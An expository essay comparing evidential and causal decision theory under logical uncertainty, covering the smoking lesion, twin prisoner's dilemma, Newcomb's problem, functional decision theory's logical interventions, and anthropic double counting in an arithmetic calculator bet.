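# Causal decision theory under logical uncertainty, compared with evidential decision theory

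## What do evidential and causal decision theory say, and what does uncertainty about mathematics add?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among acts when it is unsure of their outcomes. An outcome's *utility* is a number for how much the agent wants it. To find an act's *expected utility*, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's utility by the probability of that outcome if it performs the act, then adds up the results. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Since the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle called Newcomb's problem in 1969, decision theorists have disagreed about how to interpret the "if" in that definition. Evidential decision theorists use the probability of the outcome given the news that the agent performs the act, while causal decision theorists use how probable the act would make the outcome.

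Evidential and causal decision theory recommend the same act in most everyday choices. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a student who is 90% confident of passing an exam if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Her utilities are 1 for passing after studying, −8 for failing after studying, 5 for passing without studying and −2 for failing without studying. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. Studying is evidence that she will pass because it helps her pass, so both theories recommend it. They differ only when an act is correlated with something it does not cause.

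### Two formulas

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) ranks acts by

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(o | a) is its probability conditional on the agent's taking act a. An agent who follows EDT picks the act that it would be happiest to learn it had taken. The formula has one gap: if the agent is already certain that it will not take some act, the conditional probability does not exist. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, simply leave such acts out of the comparison.

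*Causal decision theory* ranks acts by

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) · U(o).

The *do* notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and stands for an intervention on a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. To intervene on the act, the agent sets its node to a chosen value and cuts the arrows leading into it, so that the act no longer carries any information about its causes. The agent then recomputes the probabilities of everything downstream of the act and leaves all other probabilities unchanged. The original version of CDT is called *physical CDT* here because it considers only physical effects, while some newer theories also count effects that are not physical.

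Smoking is the usual example of the difference. Suppose, as tobacco companies once suggested, that smoking does not cause cancer and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In the textbook chapter's version, smoking has a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10, and the probability of cancer is 0.8 given that you smoke and 0.2 given that you do not. The evidential formula gives −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so the EDT agent abstains. The CDT agent uses the same probability of cancer, q, for both acts, which gives 1 − 10q for smoking and −10q for abstaining. Smoking is better by 1 whatever q is, so the CDT agent smokes. On the causal view, the EDT agent gives up the pleasure of smoking for evidence that it will not get cancer, without doing anything to prevent it.

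Evidential theorists can reply with an argument from the philosopher Ellery Eells, who held that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has the evidence that her choice would provide. If the gene works through a desire to smoke, and she can feel that desire, then she learns nothing more about her genes by lighting a cigarette, and EDT lets her smoke. How far this defence reaches is still disputed. *Operationalizing FDT*, a recent attempt to turn one of the newer causal theories into a procedure, leaves open whether an EDT agent would smoke, and even whether EDT is specified well enough to settle the question.

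One general argument for EDT is that it needs only conditional probability, which is a clear notion, and not causation, which is contested. Another comes from Richard Jeffrey's theory of utility, in which an act's evidential expected utility equals its desirability, so a causal theorist must accept that a rational agent sometimes passes over the more desirable act. In favor of CDT, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that a good decision aims at a good outcome rather than at evidence of one.

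### The psychological twins

The smoking case makes EDT look bad. A version of the prisoner's dilemma does the same for physical CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her exact psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and each knows that the other reasons in just the same way from the same considerations. The agent's own payoffs are these:

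| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

We count each dollar as one unit of utility. The EDT agent treats her own choice as conclusive evidence of her twin's, so the probability that the twin cooperates is 1 given that she cooperates and 0 given that she defects. Cooperating is therefore worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000, so she cooperates.

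The agent who follows physical CDT draws a graph. The twins' shared way of thinking has one arrow to her act and another to her twin's act, and both acts have arrows to the payoff. When she intervenes on her own act she cuts the arrow that joins it to the shared way of thinking, and her twin's act stays as it was. Let p be her probability that the twin cooperates. Cooperating is then worth

1,000,000p,

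and defecting is worth

1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000.

Defecting wins by $1,000 for every value of p. Her twin does the same sum, both defect, and each leaves with $1,000.

Defenders of physical CDT accept this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article treats cooperation here as *auspicious* (a good sign) but not *efficacious* (a means to anything good), because the agent would have been $1,000 richer had she defected, whatever her twin does. Critics reply that this comparison uses combinations that cannot occur. An agent cannot defect while her exact twin cooperates, yet the sum above gives that case the weight p. Yudkowsky and Soares add a simpler test, which is how much a theory's followers can expect to earn, and by that test physical CDT loses $999,000 per twin.

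The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the box and a visible $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the box if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. The EDT agent takes only the box and the CDT agent takes both, for the same reasons that they cooperate and defect, respectively, in the dilemma.

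### Uncertainty about mathematics

Neither formula specifies what kinds of fact the probabilities are about. The usual examples are coins, diseases and other people's choices, but an agent can be just as unsure about mathematics. It may not know, for example, whether the square of some whole number leaves the remainder 139926 when divided by 314159. If one does, then 139926 is a *quadratic residue* modulo 314159, as the notes *Quadratic Residues* define the term. Because 314159 is prime, and exactly half of the non-zero remainders for any odd prime are quadratic residues, somebody who has not done the calculation has good reason to give the statement a probability of 50%. Yet the answer does not depend on chance, since arithmetic allows only one, and someone with enough patience could work it out by hand.

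*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about mathematical statements whose truth is settled but which the agent has not worked out. Textbook probability theory does not allow for it. Bloom and Demski explain in *Logical Uncertainty* that the theory typically assumes an agent with perfect knowledge of logic, who would give every mathematical truth a probability of 1 and every falsehood a probability of 0. Real agents don't have time to work out all of these probabilities, so they must make choices while many mathematical questions are still open to them.

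One of the open questions concerns the agent itself. If the agent is deterministic, as a computer program may be, its decision procedure is a mathematical function that takes its beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. What this function returns for given inputs is as fixed as the sum of 6288 and 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if the function returns "cooperate", there is no possible world in which it returns "defect" for the same inputs. However, the agent cannot look the result up. The only general way to find out what a procedure returns is to run it, and for the agent, running it is deciding. Until it has finished, both answers are possible as far as it knows. The agent needs this uncertainty, because if an EDT agent were certain of its choice in advance, its formula would be undefined for every other act, and it would have nothing to compare the chosen act against.

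In physical CDT, the twins resemble each other because of whatever in their past made them think alike. A model that includes mathematical facts can add a node for the output of the procedure both twins run, with an arrow from it to each twin's act. A theorist who keeps the causal formula can then intervene on that node instead of on the agent's act. Both acts then change together, so cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000, and the agent cooperates.

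Theories that intervene on the output of the agent's decision procedure are *logical causal decision theories* (logical CDT), and the best known is Yudkowsky and Soares's *functional decision theory* (FDT). Setting a mathematical fact to a value it may not have is odd and needs its own account, but the approach is still attractive. In the smoking case, the gene does not run the agent's decision procedure, so the intervention leaves the probability of cancer unchanged and the agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares claim, based on such cases, that FDT has the benefits of both older theories without the drawbacks of EDT. However, the twin and smoking cases are a small sample, and much of the trouble with EDT appears only when an agent has many copies, learns things and places bets.

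### Copies, evidence and the moment of judgement

Discussions of that trouble use a handful of terms, and two thought experiments are enough to explain most of them.

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, erasing her memory of the first awakening before the second. She cannot tell the awakenings apart. In the red-jacket case, ten people, including you, sit out of each other's sight. If a fair coin lands heads, one of them, picked at random, gets a red jacket. If it lands tails, all ten do. You see that you are wearing a red jacket.

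An *instance* is one physical occurrence of a decision procedure. Beauty's Monday and Tuesday awakenings are two instances, and so are the psychological twins in their two rooms. Whether other instances matter to an agent depends on what it wants. An agent with *selfish* values cares only about what happens to itself, while one with *impartial* values cares equally about what happens to everyone. If each person in red is offered a bet that loses $1 on tails, a selfish person counts a possible loss of $1, while an impartial person who expects the others to choose as she does counts a possible loss of $10.

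What should you believe about the coin once you have seen the jacket? Philosophers call questions of this kind *anthropic*, since the evidence includes the fact that it is you who have it. Write N(w) for the number of observers in a possible world w who have exactly your evidence. The *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA) weights each world by that number:

P(w | my evidence) is proportional to P(w) · N(w).

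For the jackets, this gives tails ten times the weight of heads, or a probability of 10/11. For Beauty, who counts awakenings as observers, it gives tails 2/3. *Minimal-reference-class updating* only rules out the worlds where N(w) is zero, leaving the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Somebody wears red and Beauty wakes at least once whichever way the coin lands, so tails stays at 1/2 in both cases. If nobody got a jacket on heads, both rules would give tails a probability of 1.

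Neither rule is generally accepted. The essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* traces the dispute to disagreement about how to interpret the evidence "I observe a red jacket." One reading treats your place among the ten as something you might have drawn at random, which makes your red jacket surprising if the coin landed heads. On the other reading, you were always going to be the person you are, and you have learned only that somebody who sees what you see exists, so the jacket isn't surprising even if the coin landed heads.

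Agents can also differ in which beliefs they act on. An *updateful* agent evaluates its acts using beliefs revised by everything it has observed. An *updateless* agent finds the policy (a plan for every observation it might make) that was best according to its prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything, and follows it. The two act differently in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver will take you to town if she believes that you will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't make you pay, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind would cost you the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once in town, an updateful agent who follows EDT or physical CDT keeps the money because it has already had the ride. The updateless agent pays because, under the prior, the policy of paying has an expected cost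 of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990, while the policy of refusing has an expected cost of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000.

Logical uncertainty makes updatelessness harder to accept. When a coin decides between two worlds, the updateless agent still cares about the one that could have come about but didn't. If a digit of pi decides instead, that other world is logically impossible. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* compares an agent who pays for the sake of such a world to somebody who has to pay up because 2 + 2 = 4.

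A choice or policy is *ex ante optimal* if it is best in expectation as judged before any observation is made. Suppose that at each awakening Beauty may take a bet that wins her $1 if the coin landed tails and loses her L dollars if it landed heads. A policy of accepting wins twice on tails and loses once on heads, so on Sunday its expected total is ½ × 2 − ½ × L dollars. Accepting is therefore ex ante optimal as long as L is below 2. An updateless agent meets this standard by construction, at least relative to its prior, so the anthropic rule it believes makes no difference to its bets, though the rule matters a great deal for an updateful agent.

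### Three kinds of surprising behaviour

Beauty's bet also shows the first of the three, *double counting*, which means letting one piece of evidence raise both the probability of a world and the number of instances credited to the choice in that world. An updateful Beauty who combines EDT with SIA thinks tails is twice as likely as heads because it contains two awakenings. She then credits her decision with two wins on tails, because her other awakening will decide as she does. As *Operationalizing FDT* notes, she bets at odds of 4 to 1, so she will risk losing almost $4 if the coin lands heads, where the ex ante limit is $2. An agent with many copies makes the same mistake when it relies on a fallible calculator to bet on the quadratic residue.

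Under EDT, twins cooperate because each one's choice is evidence about the other's. *Lost cooperation* can occur when that evidence weakens. If an agent first learns what a similar agent has done, her own choice provides little further evidence about it, and she may defect. Choosing a successor, an agent built to make later decisions, can have the same effect. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes Alice and Bob, who each deploy a successor to play a game in which either successor can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice thinks that her choice of successor is no evidence about Bob's choice or about what his successor will do. She also thinks Bob is equally likely to deploy a program that always defects or one that would almost certainly make the same choice as a matching program of hers. Her matching program would cooperate, for an expected gain of about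 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. Alice still deploys a program that always defects, because she thinks a cooperating successor would cost her $1 without affecting what Bob's side sends. If Bob reasons the same way, both get nothing, though each could have had $9.

The third is *paying for good news*, which means giving up something of value for an act or arrangement that improves the agent's evidence without changing the facts. Lewis objected that EDT endorses "managing the news" and commends the ostrich as rational. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think he was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem was the wrong example, since theories such as FDT also recommend taking only the closed box. An exercise in the textbook chapter comes closer to the ostrich. Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time and threatens to show you what is in the closed box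 unless you pay her 100,000. If she shows you, you will take both boxes whatever you see, which for an EDT agent is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. If she does not, you will take only the closed box, which is worth 950,000, or 850,000 after the fee, so the EDT agent pays to avoid seeing the contents.

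## How can a causal decision theory treat a mathematical fact as a cause?

Suppose engineers program two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, to do the same long multiplication. You can inspect every circuit in both machines and still not know what number they will display, because you haven't done the multiplication, but you know they will display the same number. An ordinary causal graph cannot represent this state of knowledge. In such a graph, if neither machine affects the other, their displays should be independent once you know all the physical causes they share. But even though you know those causes, you could still infer one display from the other.

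The remedy is to add a node for the answer to the multiplication, with an arrow to each calculator's display. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an early statement of this approach, argues that a graph appears to need such cause-like nodes to represent uncertainty about the outputs of known computations. The new node works like a physical common cause even when the calculators are faulty. If two calculators show 17 and a third shows 18, you would infer that the answer is probably 17 and that the third calculator made an error.

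Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) treats the agent itself the same way. The agent is a computation, and it does not know its own output while it is still deciding, so that output can have a node too.

### Intervening on the output

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a forerunner of FDT, and the two share a basic construction. The agent goes through five steps:

1. Draw a causal graph of the situation, with nodes for its own act, the outcome and whatever else matters.
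2. Add a node D for the output of its decision procedure. Draw arrows from D to its own act, to the act of every other instance of the procedure, and to the prediction of anyone who works out what the procedure will return.
3. Set D to an act a, and cut any arrows that lead into D. This is the logical intervention.
4. Recompute every node downstream of D and leave the others as they were.
5. Multiply the utility of each outcome by its new probability and add up the results.

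After repeating the last three steps for every act, the agent picks the act with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(D = a)) · U(o).

This is the formula of physical CDT with D in place of the physical act. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, physical CDT intervenes on a token, which is one particular act, while FDT intervenes on the type that the act belongs to.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, D has one arrow to the agent's act and another to the prediction. Setting D to "one box" gives the closed box a 99% chance of holding the $1,000,000, so the expected value is $990,000. Setting D to "both boxes" gives 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box, and it doesn't have to believe that any signal travels back in time. As *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* explains, the agent's present act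 and the predictor's past act both descend from the same computation, so the agent recalculates both.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor to use a mental model, a computer simulation or a set of notes instead of running the agent's procedure line by line, as long as the method reliably gives the same answer. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of both depends on that function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*, and physical causation is a special case of it. If a scribe in Paris copies a calculator's display, her note depends on the calculator's output both causally and subjunctively. If that calculator and another one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither color depends on the other in either way, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green. Levinstein and Soares (2020) brought the same notion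 into philosophy journals with *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which argues that implementations of the same function give the same results for logical reasons, even in counterfactual cases.

The two theories treat the smoking case a little differently. A TDT agent conditions on the starting point of its own computation, including its goals. An agent that wants to smoke therefore already has the evidence about the gene, which is Eells's argument again. TDT as first formulated does not cover an agent that cannot observe its own goals. Yudkowsky and Soares cover that agent by giving it two output nodes, one for the procedure of somebody who likes smoking and one for that of somebody who does not. The lesion (their counterpart of the gene) determines which node controls the act. Neither node has an arrow to the lesion or the cancer, so smoking has the higher expected utility, by the pleasure of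 smoking times the probability that the agent has the lesion. They still think the problem is badly confused and recommend that philosophers drop it.

### Observing an effect before making the choice

An act's physical effects come after it, so an agent that is still choosing cannot have observed them. Logical effects can come before the act. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver predicts what the agent's procedure will return, and she takes the agent to town only if she predicts that it will pay. When the agent is in town deciding whether to pay, it has therefore already observed an effect of D.

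Pearl's *do* operator was not designed for this situation. *Operationalizing FDT* points out that there are two ways to describe it. You can cut the arrows into the act and then condition on the act, or you can cut the arrows, forget the values of everything downstream, and then condition. For a physical act the two descriptions are equivalent, because there is nothing downstream to forget. For D they are not. The post adds a further choice, which is whether to cut the incoming arrows at all, and so arrives at four versions of the logical *do* operator. Here is how each handles the hitchhiker, with the same driver, fare and loss as before:

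| | Keep the observation "I am in town" | Forget the observation |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut the arrows into D** | Paying: −$1,000. Refusing: $0. The agent refuses. | Paying: −$10,990. Refusing: −$990,000. The agent pays. |
| **Leave the arrows into D** | Paying: −$1,000. Refusing: $0. The agent refuses. | Paying: −$10,990. Refusing: −$990,000. The agent pays. |

An agent that keeps the observation is sure of its ride whatever value it gives D, so paying only costs it $1,000. An agent that forgets the observation has to work out again whether it would be in town, so it arrives at the updateless agent's figures, although it does so by forgetting one fact and not by going back to its prior. (With a driver who never errs, refusing in town would have a probability of zero, and an agent that kept its observation could not give refusing a value at all.)

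The version that leaves the arrows and keeps the observation is ordinary EDT. The rows of the table agree because nothing the agent cares about depends on the causes of D. Suppose that a gene made people's procedures more likely to return "pay" and also shortened their lives. An agent that cut the arrows into D would ignore the gene, while one that left them would treat paying as bad news about its health. *Operationalizing FDT* does not settle which row is better. Forgetting the observation without cutting the arrows seems more likely to produce cooperation with distant agents who are merely similar, but it also leads the agent to pay in a logical form of XOR blackmail, where paying is a sign of good fortune but doesn't cause it.

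Yudkowsky and Soares get the same result as cutting and forgetting by another route. In FDT, an observation is an input to the decision function, so an agent that sees something new switches to a different output node instead of revising its probabilities. Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. The graph has one node for the output on seeing a full box and another for the output on seeing an empty one, and the prediction determines which of them controls the act. An agent that sees the $1,000,000 intervenes on the "full" node. Let q be its probability of taking both boxes if it ever saw an empty one. Setting the "full" node to "one box" is then worth

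0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q,

and setting it to "both boxes" is worth

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q.

Taking one box scores higher for every q between 0 and 1. The agent can see both the $1,000 and the $1,000,000, but it leaves the $1,000 because it imagines that a procedure that output taking both boxes would probably have found the other box empty.

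Many philosophers think this is plainly wrong. William MacAskill argues in *A critique of functional decision theory* (2019) that FDT violates a basic constraint he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain of each act's payoff must choose the act with the highest payoff. Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same complaint about blackmail in *On Functional Decision Theory*. If a single payment of $1 would save you from ruin, he thinks you should pay. People who refuse to pay rarely receive such demands, but he considers this irrelevant because you have already received one.

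Yudkowsky and Soares answer that agents who act in this way get more utility on average, and that followers of EDT and physical CDT would pay to bind their future choices in the same way if they had advance notice. They accept the consequences in hard cases such as their mechanical blackmail problem, in which a program will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs the program only if she predicts payment. When the victim would refuse, she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. Refusing therefore costs $900 on average as a policy, while paying costs $1,000, so the FDT agent refuses, even after it receives the blackmail letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged it. It would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%.

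Schwarz replies that whether CDT or FDT does better depends on which agents you compare. CDT agents do better among those actually facing a blackmailer or a full box, but FDT agents often do better among all who might face one, because fewer of them receive demands and more of them find full boxes. He admits that he cannot prove his standard is right from premises both sides accept, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no such proof either.

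The table shows that this dispute is separate from the one about mathematical causes. A theorist can intervene on D, and so take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, while keeping all observations and refusing to pay the driver. An agent that forgets only what is downstream of D is also not fully updateless. Suppose a predictor asks you for money because a digit of pi is odd. Had it been even, she would have given you a fortune, provided she expected you to pay. The digit is not downstream of your procedure, so you don't forget it. *Operationalizing FDT* concludes that an agent following its version of FDT refuses to pay unless it has separately committed to ignoring logical evidence.

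### Where the arrows come from

Most of the difficulty is in the second step of the construction, where the agent has to draw arrows from D. Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with an operator called *true*, which would take any mathematical sentence and give the agent's probabilities supposing the sentence is true. They do not know how to define this operator, so they instead require someone to supply the graph. Pearl developed methods for inferring physical causes from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that no comparable method exists for subjunctive dependence, and that finding one is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

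Logical deduction doesn't determine which way the causal arrows point. If A implies B, then the falsity of B implies the falsity of A, so the implication doesn't show which is the cause. But some mathematical facts seem to explain others. For example, there are exactly two cases in which a positive power of 3 and a positive power of 5 are 2 apart (3 and 5, and 27 and 25). *Operationalizing FDT* treats this fact as an effect of simpler arithmetic, not a cause of it. The post proposes three ways to turn this intuition into a definition, all of which rely on *conditional independence*.

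Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, neither tells you anything more about the other. The displays on Mars and Venus are correlated, but if you learn the answer to the multiplication and the machines' errors are unrelated, one display no longer helps you predict the other. Two causes of a single effect, by contrast, can be independent until you learn the effect and correlated afterwards. Patterns like these rule out many graphs, but they do not always determine the direction of an arrow. A chain from A through B to C fits the same probabilities as the reversed chain, even though intervening on A has quite different results in the two. The post suggests that real graphs contain so many variables that a wrong arrow will probably produce a wrong pattern somewhere, but it gives no proof.

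An agent that is unsure about mathematics needs a model that assigns joint probabilities to mathematical facts, and it could check those probabilities for conditional independence. The check fails once the agent knows the facts, because a statement with probability 1 is independent of everything. The agent would therefore have to return to an earlier state of its model or erase the arguments that established the facts. *Operationalizing FDT* gives no specific method for this, and it is hard to forget a fact's value without also forgetting how it bears on other facts. Suppose you know that your procedure's output matches the word on a slip of paper, but only because somebody ran the procedure, got "defect", and found "defect" on the slip. If you forget both words but remember the match, you will wrongly conclude that you can change the word on the slip by cooperating.

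**The time steps of a logical inductor.** In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and revise them each day. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each day a theorem-prover adds newly proved sentences to a list, and the inductor sets prices for a growing collection of simulated traders. Each trader is an efficient program that buys and sells by a rule, such as buying every sentence of a certain form whenever its price is below 90 cents. The inductor chooses its prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices missed a simple pattern forever, some trader could make unlimited profits from it, so the prices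 must eventually reflect the pattern. For example, the inductor should come to price the claim that a distant digit of pi is 7 at about 10 cents, long before anybody computes the digit.

An inductor's past prices record its earlier beliefs, so an agent could go back to a day when it had not yet settled the facts in question and read the joint probabilities off that day's prices. *Operationalizing FDT* mentions this possibility but does not say how to choose the day. The choice matters because prices on an early day may not reflect any connection between the procedure and the predictor, while on a late day the prices of both facts are close to 0 or 1. The guarantees for logical inductors also concern the long run, so they do not ensure sensible prices for a particular pair of sentences on a particular day.

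**Shared structure in arguments.** The *Kolmogorov complexity* K of a piece of text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Two texts X and Y have algorithmic mutual information

I(X; Y) = K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y),

which is positive if it takes less code to print them together than to print them separately. The third proposal applies the same idea to proofs. Two statements are dependent if the shortest proof of both is shorter than the shortest proofs of each put together, because the two proofs can then share steps. Since people are often confident of mathematical statements that nobody has proved, the post would replace proofs with *heuristic arguments*, which give good reasons for a statement but stop short of proving it. The usual argument that there are infinitely many pairs of primes 2 apart is an example. A number near n is prime with a frequency of about 1/ln n, so if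 n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime about 1/(ln n)² of the time, and these frequencies add up to infinity.

This proposal doesn't require anyone to forget anything, since a proof has the same length whether or not you know it. But it seems to detect only one kind of dependence. A commenter on the post observed that having a proof of A can never make B harder to prove, whereas one event can make another less probable. Mutual information is also symmetrical, so the direction of the arrows still has to come from patterns of conditional independence. The post's author has yet to check whether the resulting graphs match intuition.

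The procedure in *Operationalizing FDT* currently begins with an intuitive guess. The agent writes down the graph that seems right, tests it for conditional independence, and revises it until it passes. The author says a proper formalization would not need the guess.

### Supposing something impossible

When an agent sets D to an act that its procedure does not return, it supposes something mathematically false. Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, doubts that anybody knows how to do this. Mathematicians suppose impossible things in order to derive contradictions. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime, derive a larger one, and reject the supposition. But any statement follows from a mathematical falsehood. If the procedure really returns "one box", supposing in this way that it returns "both boxes" implies both that the closed box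 is empty and that it holds $1,000,000.

This is a practical problem for some agent designs. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses one approach based on graphs and another based on proof search. In a simple proof-search design, the agent looks for proofs of the form "if my procedure returns a, the utility is u" and takes the act with the best result. If it can prove that its procedure does not return a, it can prove this statement for every value of u.

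The graph gives defenders of FDT a partial answer. The agent sets D to "both boxes", cuts the arrows into D and recalculates what is downstream. Because this removes the connection between D and the arithmetic that determines its real value, the agent never combines "D is 'both boxes'" with the axioms of arithmetic, and so it meets no contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the result to notes on scratch paper, which can be useful without describing a possible world. However, the answer depends on having the right graph. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* shows how difficult it is to specify one, using Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Taken literally, the supposition implies that 0 is not equal to 0. It could also mean that addition follows a different rule for some numbers. Whoever builds the graph has to choose an interpretation before working out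 what else would be true in that world.

Schwarz raises a similar question about FDT. Suppose an agent's decision procedure in fact returns B in one problem and B′ in another. If we imagine that it returns A in the first, may we still assume that it returns B′ in the second? If not, the agent may choose an act in one problem because of what a different act would achieve in another.

He also argues that the revised probabilities would not be genuine probabilities, because they would give the axioms of arithmetic a probability of 1 but give a probability of 0 to something those axioms imply. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT satisfies a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected utility from conditions on preference and belief. The objection to that claim is serious, because the theorem assumes coherent probabilities. It is less serious as an objection to the whole project,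 because any agent that is unsure about arithmetic, including an EDT agent, already has incoherent probabilities. The EDT agent does have one advantage. As long as it is unsure what its procedure will return, each possible output has a positive probability, so it can condition on any of them in the ordinary way without supposing something it believes to be false.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend impossible suppositions in two further ways. First, they point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This comparison suits an agent that has not yet worked out its own output, but not one that is already nearly certain of it. Second, they argue that physical CDT has the same problem, because a deterministic agent can perform only one act and its other options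 are impossible too. Schwarz disagrees, arguing that when a causal theorist imagines you taking one box, she imagines that your decision function returns "one box", which is possible because you could have been an agent with a different function.

That reply suggests a way to avoid impossible suppositions. Schwarz asks why the agent should not make an ordinary supposition instead, that it is the kind of agent that chooses A in the present problem. This works well when a predictor has studied the agent, because she would have seen different evidence if the agent had been different. It seems to fail for copies with no physical connection to the agent. If the agent had been of another kind, a duplicate on the far side of the universe would still have been the same, so the agent's choice would make no difference to what it expects the duplicate to do. Influence over such copies therefore seems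 to require the impossible supposition.

### Which procedure the agent is running

The arrows from D go to every instance of the agent's procedure, so drawing them requires deciding what counts as an instance. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact of the matter, so FDT is deeply indeterminate. For example, two machines might receive the same inputs, with one showing a green light whenever the other shows a red one. They compute opposite functions if green means "cooperate" on both machines, but the same function if green means "cooperate" on the first and "defect" on the second, and nothing inside the machines determines what the lights mean.

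It is also unclear how much detail the description of the procedure should include. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the agent's whole world model is an input to the function, so a twin who has one different belief about tomorrow's weather is, strictly speaking, evaluating the function at another point. If we describe the procedure very generally, it has instances everywhere. Schwarz gives the example of a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable, but who values his existence and has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT returned "no children", the man would probably never have been born, so under FDT he should have them. A commenter objected that the father must then have been just as miserable, and the grandfather before him, so the story cannot be consistent all the way back. Schwarz replied that he meant the father's choice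 to be only probably the same, which avoids the contradiction.

Defenders of FDT reply that every decision theory faces this problem, since anyone who wants to predict what a calculator will display has to recognize that a particular lump of metal and plastic is doing addition. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) add in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that physical CDT is underspecified in a similar way. Its graphs contain a single node for the agent's act, but a real act arises from many transistors or neurons. It can also be hard to say where the agent stops and its environment begins, especially if the agent is spread over several machines.

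The comparison is fair up to a point, but the ambiguity usually matters more for FDT. Wherever the physical causal theorist draws the line around an act, she still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. For FDT, the answer depends on whether the predictor's model of the agent counts as an instance or as a reliable guide to one. If it does, taking one box is better by $979,000, and if it does not, taking both is better by $1,000. An agent that is unsure can give the first possibility a probability r, and one box is then better whenever

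979,000r > 1,000(1 − r),

that is, whenever r is above 1/980, or about 0.1%. An agent can therefore act sensibly without knowing exactly which things run its procedure, provided that there is something to know. If MacAskill is right that there is no fact about whether the model is an instance, then r is not the probability of anything, and the agent has to choose it in some other way.

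## How does evidential decision theory count the same evidence twice?

Beauty's bets in the first section were a brief example of double counting. The computer scientist Paul Christiano devised a cleaner one, in which the agent bets on an arithmetic statement. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* lists his example among the main objections to combining EDT with SIA.

### The calculator bet

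X is the statement that 139926 is a quadratic residue modulo 314159. You have not worked out whether X is true, so you give it a probability of 50%. You check it on a calculator that displays the wrong answer at random 1% of the time, and it displays "true". Somebody now offers you a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false.

If you are the only person involved, you should refuse the bet. The display raises your probability for X to 99%, so the bet is worth 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01. You would need to be more than 99.9% confident in X for the bet to be worth accepting.

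Now suppose that the universe is big enough to contain a very large number N of copies of you, each with its own calculator and the same offer. You care about the total winnings of all the copies, and you follow EDT. The copies that also see "true" are in exactly your position, so if you accept, you can be sure that they accept too. If X is true, 0.99N copies see "true", and together they win $0.99N. If X is false, only 0.01N copies see "true", and together they lose 0.01N × $1,000 = $10N. With the probabilities you hold after seeing the display, accepting is worth

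0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N = 0.88N dollars,

so you accept. With the probabilities you held before, the same policy is worth

0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 10N ≈ −4.5N dollars.

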